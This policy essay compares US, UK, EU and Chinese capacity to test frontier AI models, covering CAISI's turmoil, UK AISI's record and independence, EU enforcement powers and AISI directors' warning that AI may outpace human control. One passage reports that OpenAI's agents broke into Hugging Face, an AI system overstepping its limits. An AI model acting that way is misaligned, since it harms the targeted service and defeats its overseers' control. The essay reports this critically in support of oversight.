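The case for the United States starts with its companies, whose staff know more than any government about how the leading models fail. The government also has rare expertise, as shown by its classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. According to the Asia Society, Anthropic and the nuclear security agency that runs those tests have also built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers. No other country is known to have anything comparable. The Commerce Department has also shown that it can take a model off the market.

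But a company's knowledge helps the public only if the company shares it, and CAISI has become a weaker intermediary. The White House removed its head in April, the replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News, although NIST issued new draft guidance on testing later that month. Few people can check the secret evidence held in the United States, even though it may well be the best of any country's.

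Britain has the strongest public record of testing. DSIT, the department that has housed UK AISI, calls the institute the world's leading government body of its kind and says it has tested more than 30 advanced models. Praise from its own department is weak evidence, but the institute's work supports it. The institute publishes difficult tests and results that embarrass developers and sometimes itself, and even a Chinese state-backed laboratory uses its software. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't contradict Britain's lead, because testers can evaluate one model several times.

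Britain's weakness is that others can take away its access, as the White House briefly did in September. In a letter that month, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether ministers had confidence in developers' own tests before release. The independence of UK AISI also needs watching. Several of its senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which partly explains their skill, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new government biosecurity laboratory. A government that depends on those companies for research may be more reluctant to criticise them, though none of this shows that the institute has softened a finding.

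Europe's supporters can reply that cooperation is least reliable when a developer has something to hide. In that case, the Commission can demand documents and access, fine the company and have the model withdrawn. It has also opened a channel for employees of AI companies to report problems, which could expose a misleading safety report that outside tests would miss. This is the best legal position of the five, but it is largely untried, and the office has fewer specialists than UK AISI for a much larger job.

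The strongest case for China's readiness is that it already makes companies submit public chatbots to regulators before launch. China could add a hacking test to that process, while other governments would have to pass new laws, over the objections of powerful companies, to get an equivalent control. This would be an advantage if China's regulators had the skill to run the test or judge the results. The Asia Society doubts that China's technical bodies have the connections they would need to test models under controlled or classified conditions. For now, China leads in control over releases but has not shown that this control would catch a dangerous model.

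The remaining view is that no state can yet demonstrate that a frontier model is safe. Some of the best support for this view comes from government testers. UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in late November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty.

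The institute's directors did not claim that its tests can keep the public safe. Its budget depends on concern about AI, which gives it some reason to emphasise danger, but it has at least as much reason to make that claim. Their warning is mainly about future systems, so it doesn't rule out narrower findings today. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, that it resisted a particular set of attacks or that a developer fixed a known fault. They can't yet show that a highly capable model will behave well across all the uses people will find for it, and if "safe" means that, the sceptics are right about all five regimes.

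Burnham wants the G-20 countries to agree on principles for AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, including independent verification of how companies develop it. The United States and China are both members. Verifiers could start with access and methods, but to decide whether a model like Heron should go on sale, they would need a limit on hacking ability, and no member has published one.
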